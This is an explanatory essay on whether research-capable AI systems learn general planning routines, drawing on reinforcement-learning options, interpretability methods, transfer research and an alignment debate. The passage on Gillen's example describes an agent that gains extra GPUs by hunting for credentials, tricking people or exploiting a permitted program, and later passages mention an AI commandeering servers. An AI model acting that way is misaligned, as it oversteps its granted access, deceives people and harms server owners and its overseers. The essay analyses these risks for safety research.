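# Reusable sub-procedures in AI systems that do research: the case for them, the evidence of transfer, and how to test for them

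## What counts as a reusable sub-procedure, and what counts as transfer

A reusable sub-procedure is a routine of several steps that a person or machine learns and then uses in many larger tasks. Programmers write such routines deliberately, as functions or subroutines. Neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, acquire whatever routines they have through training, so researchers have to infer from behaviour, or from measurements inside the network, whether a given routine exists and how widely it works. This matters because AI systems now carry out parts of scientific research. If that research depends on general routines, the same routines may also work in settings far from research, including some where developers would rather they weren't used. There is less reason to expect this if the research depends on a large stock of narrower habits.

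In an unfinished dialogue on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, Gillen and mattmacdermott (a screen name) debate what an AI capable of research must have learned. One routine that recurs in their discussion is to notice that a fact is missing, obtain it, and use it to revise the plan. Two invented cases illustrate this routine.

An AI agent, a language model that can use tools and act over many steps, has to find out which of three changes to a training recipe made an image classifier more accurate. It plans an ablation study, which removes one component at a time and measures how each removal affects accuracy. The first run, without the new data augmentation, scores 0.6 percentage points lower. The agent then notes that it does not know how much scores vary between runs of the same recipe with different random starting values. It trains the full recipe five times and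 finds that the scores spread over about half a point. It therefore decides to run every variant five times and drops another planned comparison to make room for the extra runs.

In the other case, the agent is investigating why a town council turned down a railway line in 1846. It plans to read the council's minutes for that year. The minutes mention "Mr Hale's objection" without explaining it, and the agent does not know who Hale was. It searches the land register, learns that he owned the canal wharf, and revises its plan so that it reads the canal company's letters before the rest of the minutes.

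These tasks differ completely in their tools, vocabulary and kind of evidence, but they share a sequence. It has a trigger (a pending decision depends on something unknown), a body (pick a source, consult it, judge whether the answer is good enough), an end (the answer is found, or the search has taken too much effort) and a result that the larger task uses. A sub-procedure is a multi-step routine that serves a recurring subgoal and that an agent can call within different larger tasks. Comparing two test scores does not qualify because it is a single step, or primitive, and sub-procedures are made up of primitives. A memorised script for one standard ablation study does not qualify either, because it runs only as a whole and fits only one task, even though it has many steps.

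Planning patterns are sub-procedures for choosing what to do next, for example by splitting a goal into subgoals or by finding out what one needs to know. The missing-fact routine is a planning pattern. Computing the spread of five scores is a sub-procedure but not a planning pattern, because it doesn't involve choosing what to do next.

### Options: an exact version

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, chooses an action $a$, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended this picture to courses of action that last many steps, which they named options. An option is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

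- $I$, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- $\pi$ is the policy that the agent follows while the option runs.
- $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the components specify where an option can begin ($I$), how it acts ($\pi$) and when it stops ($\beta$). The agent can take the option if the current state is in $I$. It then draws an action from $\pi$, and the environment moves to a new state, where the option either ends with probability $\beta$ or continues with another action from $\pi$. When the option ends, the agent chooses again. In Sutton and colleagues' example of opening a door, the initiation set holds the states in which a door is present, the policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and the option stops once the door is open. A single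 action is an option that always lasts one step.

Two options $a$ and $b$ can also be composed into an option $ab$, which runs $a$ until it stops and then $b$ until it stops, but skips $b$ if $a$ finishes in a state outside $b$'s initiation set. A higher-level policy chooses among the options. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that this may reduce hundreds of single steps to a handful of decisions. It also notes that a ready-made skill for opening doors saves an agent from relearning the motor control, but may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

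The missing-fact routine can be written as an option that starts in any state where the plan depends on an unknown quantity, chooses and consults sources, and stops when the agent has the answer or has used up its search budget. The budget requires a small extension, because in a basic option the decision to stop depends only on the current state, so the option cannot time out. Sutton and colleagues therefore allow "semi-Markov" options, whose decisions may depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

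Most of the difficulty lies in identifying "any state where the plan turns on an unknown quantity". The formalism defines $I$, $\pi$ and $\beta$ over a given set of states, and Sutton and colleagues do not commit to any particular approach to state abstraction, the grouping of states that differ in detail but call for the same treatment. Some part of the agent has to place states as different as a half-finished ablation study and a half-read minute book in the same initiation set, and the formalism does not explain how because it takes that set as given. Options in their original form also take no arguments. A programmer's function for looking up a fact receives the name of the fact as an input, whereas an option has access to the name only if the state already contains it. Later versions, which Klissarov and colleagues describe, fix this by attaching a goal to the option. Their survey treats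 the discovery of options as a separate problem. Finding a good hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving a single task without one, so it is worthwhile only if the agent reuses what it finds.

An observer cannot tell from a system's actions alone whether it contains options. Sutton and colleagues point out that every policy over options determines an ordinary "flat" policy over single actions, which produces the same behaviour but may have to take past events into account.

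### Reuse in human plans

Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, avoided this problem in human participants by asking them to write the hierarchy down. Participants programmed a robot in Lightbot, an educational game in which the robot must visit and switch on every light on a grid. Their programs could use five basic actions and up to four subroutines that they defined themselves. The analysis covered 171 people, none of whom had taken more than three college programming courses. They worked through ten tasks and earned a larger bonus for shorter programs.

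Preferences for short programs and for short walks by the robot did not explain every choice people made. In one task, two programs had the same length, but people more often wrote the one that made the robot take more steps. That program called its subroutine three times, while the other called its subroutine twice. To capture this preference, Correa and colleagues built a model in which each use of a subroutine makes the next use more likely. After $n$ calls, of which $n_k$ went to subroutine $k$, the next call goes to $k$ with probability $n_k/(n+\alpha)$ and to a new subroutine with probability $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to the data. On the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters (lower is better), program length scored 33,582, step count 31,769 and the reuse model 26,987. Adding step count to the reuse model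 lowered its score to 25,680, while length and step count together scored 30,549.

In this experiment, people reused subroutines more than either kind of economy would predict. Before fitting the models, the researchers had tidied the programs in ways that could favour reuse, for instance by inserting an existing subroutine wherever it would fit. When they repeated the analysis on the raw programs, the reuse models still fit better, but the fitted $\alpha$ rose from about 4 to 68, a sign that people also created many subroutines that they called only once. Correa and colleagues add that an interface with slots for subroutines may itself encourage people to use them. Because the editor was cleared between tasks, the experiment measured reuse only within a task and cannot show whether people carry a subroutine from one task to the next.

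### Transcripts, mechanisms and stored procedures

We can't ask a language model to report its hierarchy in this way and trust the result. When someone says that an AI agent "has" the missing-fact routine, they may mean any of three things, each of which can exist without the others: a pattern that recurs in the agent's transcripts (the record of what it wrote and did), a mechanism inside the network that several tasks share, or a procedure stored outside the network as text or code.

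Suppose the transcripts of the ablation study and of the railway question both contain a remark like "I don't know this yet, so I'll look it up", followed by a search. The network might still produce the remark through different components in each case, one set acquired from programming forums and the other from historical writing. The two tasks would then share a pattern but not a mechanism. Older AI systems offer a real parallel. *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) catalogues functions that recur across agent designs and describes them independently of any algorithm. Soar, a long-running model of general cognition, and the belief-desire-intention family of agents both propose candidates, commit to one and later reconsider the commitment. However, they use different algorithms, and Soar's candidates are operators while those of belief-desire-intention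 agents are plans.

The software around a model, its scaffold, can also create a pattern. ReAct, an early and influential method for building agents, prompts the model to write down a thought before it acts. A think-then-act pattern in ReAct transcripts is therefore weak evidence that the pattern comes from the network itself.

A model can also use a shared mechanism that leaves no pattern in the transcript. For example, someone might ask it which currency people use in the country whose capital is Lima, and then which licence covers the library that a certain script imports. Each question has two steps: finding an intermediate item (Peru, or the library) and then finding a property of it. If the same components carry out both steps in both cases, the network has a shared two-step routine, even though each transcript contains only a one-word answer.

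As an example of stored procedures, Wray and colleagues mention Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft that works out crafting recipes and saves them as JavaScript programs. If one of these files is deleted, the agent loses the recipe, even though its network has not changed. A different model can run the file if it is given a copy. The transcript may show only the name of a function, and the network only has to be able to pick the right one. The options formalism also covers this case because, as Klissarov and colleagues note, the components of an option can be neural networks or code.

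These differences affect what we should predict. Further training on machine-learning experiments should improve the agent's archival work if both use the same mechanism, but it need not if they share only similar wording.

### Looking inside a transformer

To find a shared mechanism, researchers have to examine the network itself. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later layers can use what earlier layers added to it.

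Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Attention heads move information between positions in the text by copying a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier tokens. Feed-forward blocks then process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed during a run, called activations, change with the input, while the model's weights are set by training and stay the same from run to run.

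A circuit is a small set of these components, with the connections between them, that accounts for the network's behaviour on one task. Two interventions help to find one. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, records an activation during one run and writes it over the corresponding activation in the other. Take a prompt in which the variation between training runs is unknown, which the model continues with "measure", and a second in which the variation is given, which it continues with "compare". If copying the output of one attention head from the first run into the second changes "compare" to "measure", that output helps to cause the choice. In ablation, the researcher disables a component, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and records which behaviours suffer. (The word means the same as in the ablation study above,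 with a part of the trained network in place of a part of the recipe.)

If disabling the head also spoils the agent's handling of Mr Hale, that is some evidence of a shared mechanism. But the head might carry something that almost every task needs, so the researcher must also check that unrelated abilities survive. If the agent still handles Mr Hale correctly, that behaviour may nonetheless have depended on the head before it was disabled, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

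A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recover some property from a network's activations without changing them. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, used both probes and interventions to look for option-like structure. They trained small networks to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order, some on a grid and some as a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained no labels for the agents' goals, but a probe on the grid-world network could still recover the current subgoal from the residual stream, with confidence that grew as the agent made more moves.

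The researchers then froze the networks and trained one small linear controller per subgoal. Each controller changes the residual stream $e$ to $e + Ue$, where $U$ is a learned matrix. Switching the controllers on in the right order solved a high proportion of tasks with longer, previously unseen sequences of subgoals. The controllers worked best in the middle layers, although the probe could read the subgoal from the middle layers through to the last. A layer where the subgoal is readable is therefore not necessarily a good place to steer behaviour. In a further experiment, an added network learned, without subgoal labels, which controller to apply and when to switch to another, which amounts to a learned stopping rule.

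This is close to finding options inside a network, but the controllers were also trained, on better demonstrations than the networks had learned from, and may have supplied some of the skill. Their success proves that a compact intervention can trigger a long, purposeful stretch of behaviour, but it leaves open whether the unmodified network organises its own behaviour through similar units.

### Transfer, composition and distance

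Transfer occurs when something learned in one set of tasks affects performance on tasks outside that set. Educational psychologists have long studied it. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, observe that even ordinary learning requires a little transfer, since no later occasion exactly repeats the first, and that there is no absolute line between ordinary learning and transfer. Near transfer connects very similar contexts, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car whose engine resembles the old ones. Far transfer connects contexts that seem remote, as when a chess player applies "take control of the center" to politics. For an agent trained only on machine-learning experiments, an ablation study of a speech recogniser would be near transfer, and the railway question would be far transfer.

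Composition means joining known parts in an arrangement that training did not include, as when the robot visits familiar colours in a new order. An agent could be very good at combining the routines of machine-learning research into new sequences and still be useless for archival research.

People often fail to show far transfer. Perkins and Salomon recount that the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that pupils who had studied Latin did no better in other subjects than pupils who had not. He concluded that transfer depends on "identical elements" in the two activities. Later experiments used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, and a disguised version about monsters who pass crystal globes to one another under equivalent rules. People who had worked on one version usually did not apply their strategy to the other until someone pointed out the connection. In the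 language of options, they had the policy but lacked the right initiation set. Perkins and Salomon also report exceptions, which suggest that planning patterns in particular may transfer. Children who learned to monitor and direct their own reading carried the habit over to social studies and mathematics.

Calling a task "far" or "unfamiliar" requires a way to judge its distance from what was learned, and psychology has not supplied one. Perkins and Salomon regard near and far as intuitive notions with no strict metric. *When and where do we apply what we learn? (2002)*, a review of a century of research, identifies nine dimensions along which transfer can vary and rejects any single estimate of how much far transfer occurs.

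The problem is worse for frontier models. Their training text is vast and mostly closed to outside inspection, so a task that looks new to an examiner may have close relatives in it. Even with full access, the examiner would need a way to measure how different two tasks are. Counting shared words would put the monster puzzle far from the Tower of Hanoi, although the two have the same logical structure, and would put two ablation studies close together even if they required quite different reasoning. Gillen, who compares how far various tasks lie from the training data, concedes that "different" is not well defined here. He thinks the measure would have to reflect the training algorithm's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. But to build such a measure, we would need to know how the model generalises, which is what is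 in dispute.

Experiments on small networks avoid this difficulty because the experimenter chooses the training data. Kobayashi and colleagues, for example, know which orders of subgoals were missing from their networks' training data. No one can list everything missing from a frontier model's training data, so claims that the model has handled something unfamiliar rest on a judgement about what the data probably contained.

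## Whether research requires general planning patterns

In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue with mattmacdermott, Jeremy Gillen approaches the problem of unfamiliar tasks by starting from an AI that can already produce research results new to humanity and working backward to what it must have learned. "Consequentialist" here means choosing actions for the outcomes they lead to.

The dialogue followed a change of mind. Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, withdrew his earlier belief that language models could become superhuman research helpers without acquiring goals, provided that developers fine-tuned them only lightly. He now thinks that research takes an algorithm that picks actions because of their expected results, since nothing else copes with new obstacles. In reply, mattmacdermott agreed that a highly capable system must be able to work towards goals, but denied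 that it must pursue one fixed goal in every context. The part of their debate that concerns reusable sub-procedures comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Research keeps raising obstacles that nobody could have listed in advance.
2. Overcoming them takes planning patterns, such as the missing-fact routine.
3. An AI that succeeds at novel research has used these patterns in many new situations, so it cannot have overfitted them (tied them too closely to the situations in its training).
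4. The patterns should therefore work in most other contexts too.

Gillen gives the example of an agent that realises, in the middle of a six-month machine-learning project, that it needs more computing power. It looks for sources, finds a server with GPUs (the processors on which most AI training runs) and tries one way after another to get access: searching for credentials, asking people, tricking them, or exploiting a program it has permission to run. If these all fail, it goes back and looks for another source or a way to manage with less. Gillen expects an AI that can do the project to do this too. In mattmacdermott's view, it could finish the project without ever thinking of this.

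### Obstacles that nobody listed

*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) gives the fullest defence of the claim about obstacles. It considers projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, where only a tiny fraction of possible action sequences succeed and we can describe the outcome we want but not the steps. The obstacles are also often unlike earlier ones. The designer of a fusion rocket may have to test a supplier's steel, then renegotiate or switch suppliers depending on the results. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, to compute integrals they needed.

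The claim is hard to deny for projects of that size, and it is partly true by definition, because Barnett and Gillen define "hard tasks" by their novel and diverse obstacles. It is less secure for more routine work. Barnett and Gillen exclude relatively simple programming, and a standard ablation study on a familiar model may not raise any new kind of obstacle. One commenter on Gillen's shortform post argued that developers might get enough safety research from human-level systems run in scaffolds that superhuman systems would not matter much. Gillen answered that his argument also applies to human-level generality. It may, but its strength depends on how much novelty the research involves, and Barnett and Gillen offer only an informal scale of novelty, which runs from copying training data, through finding new Go strategies, to inventing special relativity.

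### Storing responses or working them out

Barnett and Gillen give two reasons why an AI couldn't learn a response to each obstacle during training. First, there are so many possible obstacles that preparing for all of them would take far more computation than dealing with them as they arise. Second, stored responses will generalise badly to an entirely new class of obstacle, whereas a system that has stored a target outcome can study the obstacle and look for a new way to reach that outcome.

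An agent can deal with new obstacles without planning if the right response to each feature of an obstacle doesn't depend on the other features. Suppose that every obstacle has ten features, such as measurement noise, remaining computing time and available software, and that each feature takes one of four values. There are then $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible obstacles, and an agent with a separate plan for each would need over a million plans. But if each feature can be handled independently, the agent needs only $10 \times 4 = 40$ stored responses, and it deals with any obstacle by carrying out the ten that apply. Four well-chosen obstacles would be enough to show it all 40 values during training, and it could then deal with more than a million obstacles it had never met.

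The 40 responses are not enough when features interact. If the rule for noisy measurements is to run every variant five times and the rule for scarce computing time is to run each variant once, an agent facing both conditions cannot follow both rules. In the ablation study described earlier, the agent faced this conflict and dropped a comparison. There are 45 pairs of features, each with 16 combinations of values, so storing a response for every combination takes 720 entries. Doing the same for sets of three features takes 7,680. If the right response depends on all ten features together, the agent needs the full table of 1,048,576 entries.

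A shared time limit can make all ten features interact. If each remedy takes some hours and brings some benefit, and the agent does not have time for all ten, then whether a remedy is worth its hours depends on the other nine. The agent could store the hours and benefit of each of the 40 remedies and, when an obstacle arrives, compare the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible selections. Doing this in advance for every possible obstacle would require evaluating $2^{20} \times 2^{10}$ selections, about 1.07 billion. An agent that compares selections only when it meets an obstacle, and meets 10,000 in its working life, evaluates about 10 million, or one per cent of that. If an unforeseen eleventh feature turns up, a table computed in advance has no row for it, but the agent that compares selections can include the new remedy as soon as it has used the missing-fact routine to find out how long the remedy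 takes and what it achieves.

The arithmetic supports Barnett and Gillen only where many features interact in irregular ways. A neural network fits a function to examples rather than filling in a table row by row, so if the interactions are regular it may need far fewer examples than there are rows. A large model with vast training data could also learn 720 pairwise rules, or 7,680 rules for triples. Neither Barnett and Gillen nor the two parties to the dialogue measure how strongly the obstacles in real research interact. Even where the agent must compute its response, the routine it uses need not be general. A routine that compares remedies by how many computing hours they use, for example, might be useless for a travel budget.

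### One routine or many habits

Research requires some way of finding things out. An AI doing novel science may lack the value of a physical constant or the contents of a machine's manual, and Barnett and Gillen point out that its weights cannot contain facts that nobody has discovered yet. It will also need new skills, as the inventors of Monte Carlo methods did. They add that the AI will have to direct this learning itself, because a human who decided what it should learn next would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's knowledge, and the work could proceed only as fast as the human understood them. This is an argument about efficiency. Research can still succeed if a person or a scaffold regularly asks the agent what it doesn't know, even though part of the routine for finding missing facts is then outside the network.

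A research agent may not use a single routine in every case. mattmacdermott argues that as AI systems improve, they rely more on amortised computation, meaning work done during training and stored as a ready response. A highly capable system would then have better habits than a weaker one and combine them more effectively, but it might do no more explicit search. He gives the example of two chess programs that use the same search algorithm. One judges positions with excellent learned estimates and the other with a few hand-written rules. The first plays far better and looks much more purposeful. Similarly, a research agent might have one habit for missing constants (open a reference table), another for unfamiliar error messages and a third for unexplained names in old documents. Together, these specific habits would cover most of the gaps that come up in research.

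Gillen replies that if the pieces combine into robust planning, meaning planning that still works when totally new obstacles appear, then we should predict the system's behaviour from the whole rather than the pieces. He calls any algorithm with this property consequentialist, so he considers it a tautology that consequentialist behaviour requires consequentialist algorithms. But that is true only by his definition, and we still need to know how far the robustness extends, because it can have sharp limits. The 40 stored responses keep an agent on course through a million new obstacles but fail as soon as two features interact. Barnett and Gillen themselves describe a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from a fall.

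In the second half of the dialogue, mattmacdermott considers how models store knowledge. A system that kept its knowledge as a long list of statements and had unlimited time would naturally learn to read through the whole list for anything relevant. Language models may not work like that. Some have shown a "reversal curse", in which they can name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, although one fact answers both questions. Such a model could gather what it needs for a plan about Cruise much more easily than for the corresponding plan about Pfeiffer. An apparently general routine for retrieving knowledge would then depend on arbitrary details of how the training text phrased each fact.

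In response, Gillen separates the procedure from the knowledge. People who can recite the alphabet forwards may struggle to recite it backwards, but they still know how to try. He expects a research AI to have several general strategies that start whenever something useful is unknown, such as thinking of a hundred related things or considering where the answer might be found, though they needn't always succeed. This is a reasonable answer, and it makes his claim more precise. The strategies have a very wide initiation set (the situations in which they can start) but an uneven rate of success. An agent that had the relevant knowledge within reach and never began to look for it would be evidence against the claim.

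### What success at research would prove

Gillen infers that an AI that uses such patterns to produce new results probably hasn't overfitted them by much, because otherwise it would be less useful in new research situations than we have assumed. He expects the AI to have trained on thousands of variants of the missing-fact pattern in thousands of contexts, but allows that the pattern might fail on "some strange subset of goals or plans or contexts".

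Barnett and Gillen rely on a similar induction. They say that if an AI can overcome a hundred particular obstacles on the way to a goal, it can probably overcome another from roughly the same reference class. But the reference class is hard to choose. New research situations differ in many ways, yet in all of them someone may have assigned a task, the question may be in writing, and the agent may have familiar tools for answering it. Success across many projects is good evidence that the missing-fact routine doesn't depend on anything that varies between them, but no evidence about whether it depends on features they all share. An agent that looked for missing facts only when a written question prompted it could have an excellent research record and still overlook a missing fact when nobody had asked anything.

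Two further replies from mattmacdermott make such a boundary plausible. He argues that breadth of knowledge and breadth of goal-directed reasoning can vary separately. An AI might understand how someone could take over a server without drawing on that knowledge when it plans. He also doubts that a system has a single level of goal-directedness. It might choose chess moves by looking ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect. Combining these points, he imagines a model with broad knowledge that developers fine-tune on machine-learning research. It learns to plan in that domain, borrows ideas from other domains and finds strategies that humans don't use. Some of these strategies are unwelcome, and the developers penalise those they catch. But the model never starts searching everything it knows for ways to reach its goals.

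Gillen thinks the gap between the two axes should close as capability grows. Planners often need to extend the range of things they can plan about, by learning about a new domain or searching memory for something relevant. He would find it odd if an AI did this routinely in research but failed in one case to reach knowledge stored elsewhere in its own memory, since training would have rewarded it for making that connection in thousands of situations. But training may reward the connection only where training tasks call for it, and a developer may have had no tasks in which research planning drew on knowledge about, say, other people's servers. Whether the connection forms anyway depends on how the network generalises.

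A mathematical result has the same shape as Gillen's inference, in that it goes from what an agent can achieve to what it must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a finite environment in which the agent sees the whole current state and can reach any state from any other. $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent receives goals made up of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences: a maintenance robot, for example, may either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. Its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

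$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0$, the bound is about 0.22 when $n = 11$ and 0.07 when $n = 101$. In the proof, the agent makes a series of choices between two incompatible goals. Each choice reveals which goal is more likely to succeed, and enough choices make it possible to estimate the transition probability closely. The choices of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not reveal this probability.

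An agent that is competent at long tasks must therefore carry information about how its environment works, but this doesn't show that it has a planning pattern. The theorem holds for any architecture, so an enormous lookup table with the same success rate would yield the same estimates. The theorem also assumes competence at the relevant goals, while Gillen wants to infer competence in new contexts from competence in research. Finally, it assumes that the agent always sees the full state, so the agent never has to discover a hidden fact about its situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this last assumption and extends the result to less general agents, but it too concerns what an observer can reconstruct about the environment.

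### From research to other contexts

Gillen defends his conclusion by claiming that in any genuinely novel six-month project he could find more than ten parts, especially the creative ones, that differ more from the training data than getting extra GPUs does. He infers that an AI that can do those parts should also be able to get the GPUs. mattmacdermott replied that he had no refutation. The comparison depends on the undefined word "different", though Gillen thinks our intuitive sense of it is probably close enough. mattmacdermott suspects there are better ways than intuition to think about a network's inductive biases, but isn't confident what they are or which side they would favour.

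The comparison is persuasive if networks and people find roughly the same things hard, but they may not. A creative proof step can seem unlike anything in the training text and still recombine moves that the model has practised many times, while a mundane plan to borrow a server may combine two bodies of knowledge that training never brought together. In the terms of the worked example, the proof step could be a new combination of features that don't interact, and the server plan could look familiar but involve features that do interact.

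Gillen later tries to do without a measure of distance. He argues that, with enough varied data, almost any reasonable inductive bias will lead to the same general patterns. A learner first finds something close to memorisation, but once millions of diverse scenarios have pushed it to a more general solution, that solution often generalises a good deal further than it had to. He says the GPU case doesn't even need this extra generalisation, because looking for computing power is extremely similar to what a researcher does every day. This makes his prediction about GPUs more credible, but if the GPU case is near transfer, success there is no evidence of success in most other contexts. His broad conclusion then has to rest on the claim that general solutions tend to generalise further than they need to. mattmacdermott rejects that claim outright, and gives the reversal curse as an example of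 a pattern whose generalisation depends heavily on how the learner works.

They also agree that the question about GPUs concerns the AI's propensity, what it would actually do, more than its capability. That gives mattmacdermott room for three thought experiments about training that shapes behaviour without supplying a goal:

- A model learns to output only "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah", and otherwise trains as a researcher. He is more than 80% confident that it would usually learn a simple rule for this, and would not search for strategies that produce "blah".
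- A model learns to do difficult tasks without ever using the letter "g" in its written reasoning. It might find ways around the ban, but he thinks it would probably also drift away from some methods, such as those with names like "graph aggregation".
- A second model, GPT-4, monitors the reasoning and rewards a research style like that of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. The trained model might then overlook strategies that would have worked, simply because they no longer occur to it.

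Gillen finds the single-word case convincing but doubts that it extends to longer stretches of behaviour. He accepts that the ban on "g" might shift the model's choices where a problem has many solutions, but where there is only one he expects the model to find it, because failures would have lowered its reward in training. He also expects an agent that spends six months on a problem and reads other people's work to notice which kinds of ideas it rarely has, and to correct for that in its research style. This last argument assumes a general habit of monitoring and correcting one's own thinking, so it can't be used to show that research AIs will have general habits. A reader of the dialogue suggested that training might block such re-evaluation above a certain level but not below it. The reply was that the block would have to survive months of work on a very hard problem while obstructing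 the solution.

Near the end, Gillen restates the opposing view in a form that concedes most of his argument. In this version, the AI learns general agentic patterns, but it also learns other general patterns that often override them, such as a research style, a personality or a sense of what a person wouldn't do. Such an AI might never commandeer a server, even though its planning patterns could produce a plan to do so. An observer who saw only its behavior couldn't distinguish it from an AI whose planning is too narrow to produce that plan.

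### General-purpose search

Another argument starts from what training favours. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan for it. Such a process is retargetable, because changing the goal input points it at a new goal. A simple example is a route-finding program that accepts any start and end point.

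People planning a trip to the grocery store handle one constraint at a time, the tightest first, and leave the details until later. If their calendar is full and there are shops everywhere, they look for a free hour first and then pick whichever shop is nearby at that hour. Listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is how many people picture search, is far too slow for most real problems.

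johnswentworth expects trained systems to contain a general version of search because subproblems are themselves search problems and a retargetable process can call itself to solve them. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, a program can look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento and from Sacramento to Seattle, using the same method with different end points. One compact routine can therefore serve at every level, which isn't possible for a process with a fixed goal.

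The other feature is that heuristics, the rules of thumb that make search fast enough to be useful, tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal, so a general search process can reuse them for new goals. For someone short of time, "find a free slot first" helps with meetings, holidays and shopping, because the same constraint applies to all three. There are also general ways of producing heuristics. A planner can ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem and use the answer as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests where to explore first. Cached solutions to common subproblems make search faster still, so on this account search uses memorised material.

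According to johnswentworth, training should favour general planning patterns because it favours compact solutions. If a behaviour needs fewer of a network's parameters, more parameters can vary without spoiling it, so the solution takes up a larger volume of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find it. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis added that agents in the real world constantly meet situations for which they could not have memorised a response, which puts direct pressure on them to become general.

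Even if all this held, it would only partly support Gillen. The definition covers finding promising plans but not gathering information, updating one's model of the world or noticing when a plan needs revision, which johnswentworth lists as separate parts of problem-solving. It therefore leaves out noticing that a fact is missing and obtaining it.

Ivan Vendrov had already argued against inner search in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022). He uses "search" in a narrower sense, to mean a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. Such a program can be very short, but short programs can also be extremely slow, and a network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. He imagines, for illustration, a massively parallel computation with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Evaluating each candidate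 uses capacity that could have gone into a better direct response. He expects training under such limits to produce something more like "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", except perhaps in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

This also bears on Barnett and Gillen's argument that handling obstacles as they arise takes less total computation than preparing for every one. Vendrov considers how much computation a network can do at the moment it has to respond. A method that needs less computation in total can still need too much at that moment, as evaluating 1,024 selections would if the agent had time for only 50.

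Commenting on johnswentworth's post, Vendrov called general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument and said that he had moved substantially towards expecting search inside trained networks. He kept two objections. One is that the argument from recursion applies to recurrent architectures, in which a network can feed results back through the same components. In a transformer's forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To apply the same routine to a problem's subproblems, and then to their subproblems, a transformer would need copies of the routine at several depths, which would largely remove the saving that made the routine attractive.

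Vendrov also objected to the claim that training favours compact networks. He thought that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours networks whose weights are small overall, which is not the same as having a short description. If training selected mainly for compactness, he would have expected developers to be able to shrink GPT-3, a language model from 2020, by a factor of 10 to 100. He said they managed about a factor of two before performance collapsed, but cited no measurement. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two is already a lot, since it would leave half of all directions in parameter space free, and that free directions need not line up with individual parameters that developers could delete. He also had unpublished mathematics suggesting that small weights and low complexity are more closely related than Vendrov supposed. The exchange did not settle whether training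 favours compactness, so one of the main reasons for expecting it to prefer one general routine to many specific ones remains uncertain.

### Search in written reasoning

Vendrov's point about architecture applies to a single forward pass, but research agents use many. They write out their reasoning, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text can hold what a search process needs to remember. An agent might write that it cannot choose between two variants until it knows how much scores vary between runs, make measuring that variation its new goal, work on it with the same network, and then return to the original comparison. Changing the goal is easy because the goal is text. The reasoning can also run for thousands of tokens, which allows more computation than a single pass.

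In the dialogue, Gillen accepts that models such as o1, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers, might achieve robust planning this way. If they do, he says, another algorithm is running on top of the language model, and we can't infer how that algorithm generalises from what we know about how transformers generalise. Researchers might therefore find no search inside the forward pass of a model that searches effectively in its written reasoning.

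The disagreement about habits also applies to written reasoning. When mattmacdermott asks whether competent behaviour needs more consequentialist algorithms, he explicitly includes the patterns that models use in written reasoning among those algorithms. An agent that writes "what don't I know yet?" only because write-ups of experiments tend to include such questions may stop writing it when the task no longer resembles an experiment. Written reasoning makes general-purpose search possible for a transformer, but training may not produce it.

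### What each view predicts

Under both views, a research AI could handle obstacles it has never met, so a record of new results cannot show which view is right. The views predict different limits to its abilities, and the table lists four places to look for them.

| Situation | If general planning patterns do the work | If combined habits do the work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent trains further on finding missing facts in machine-learning experiments | It also gets better at archival questions with different tools and vocabulary | It improves mainly on tasks that call for the same habits |
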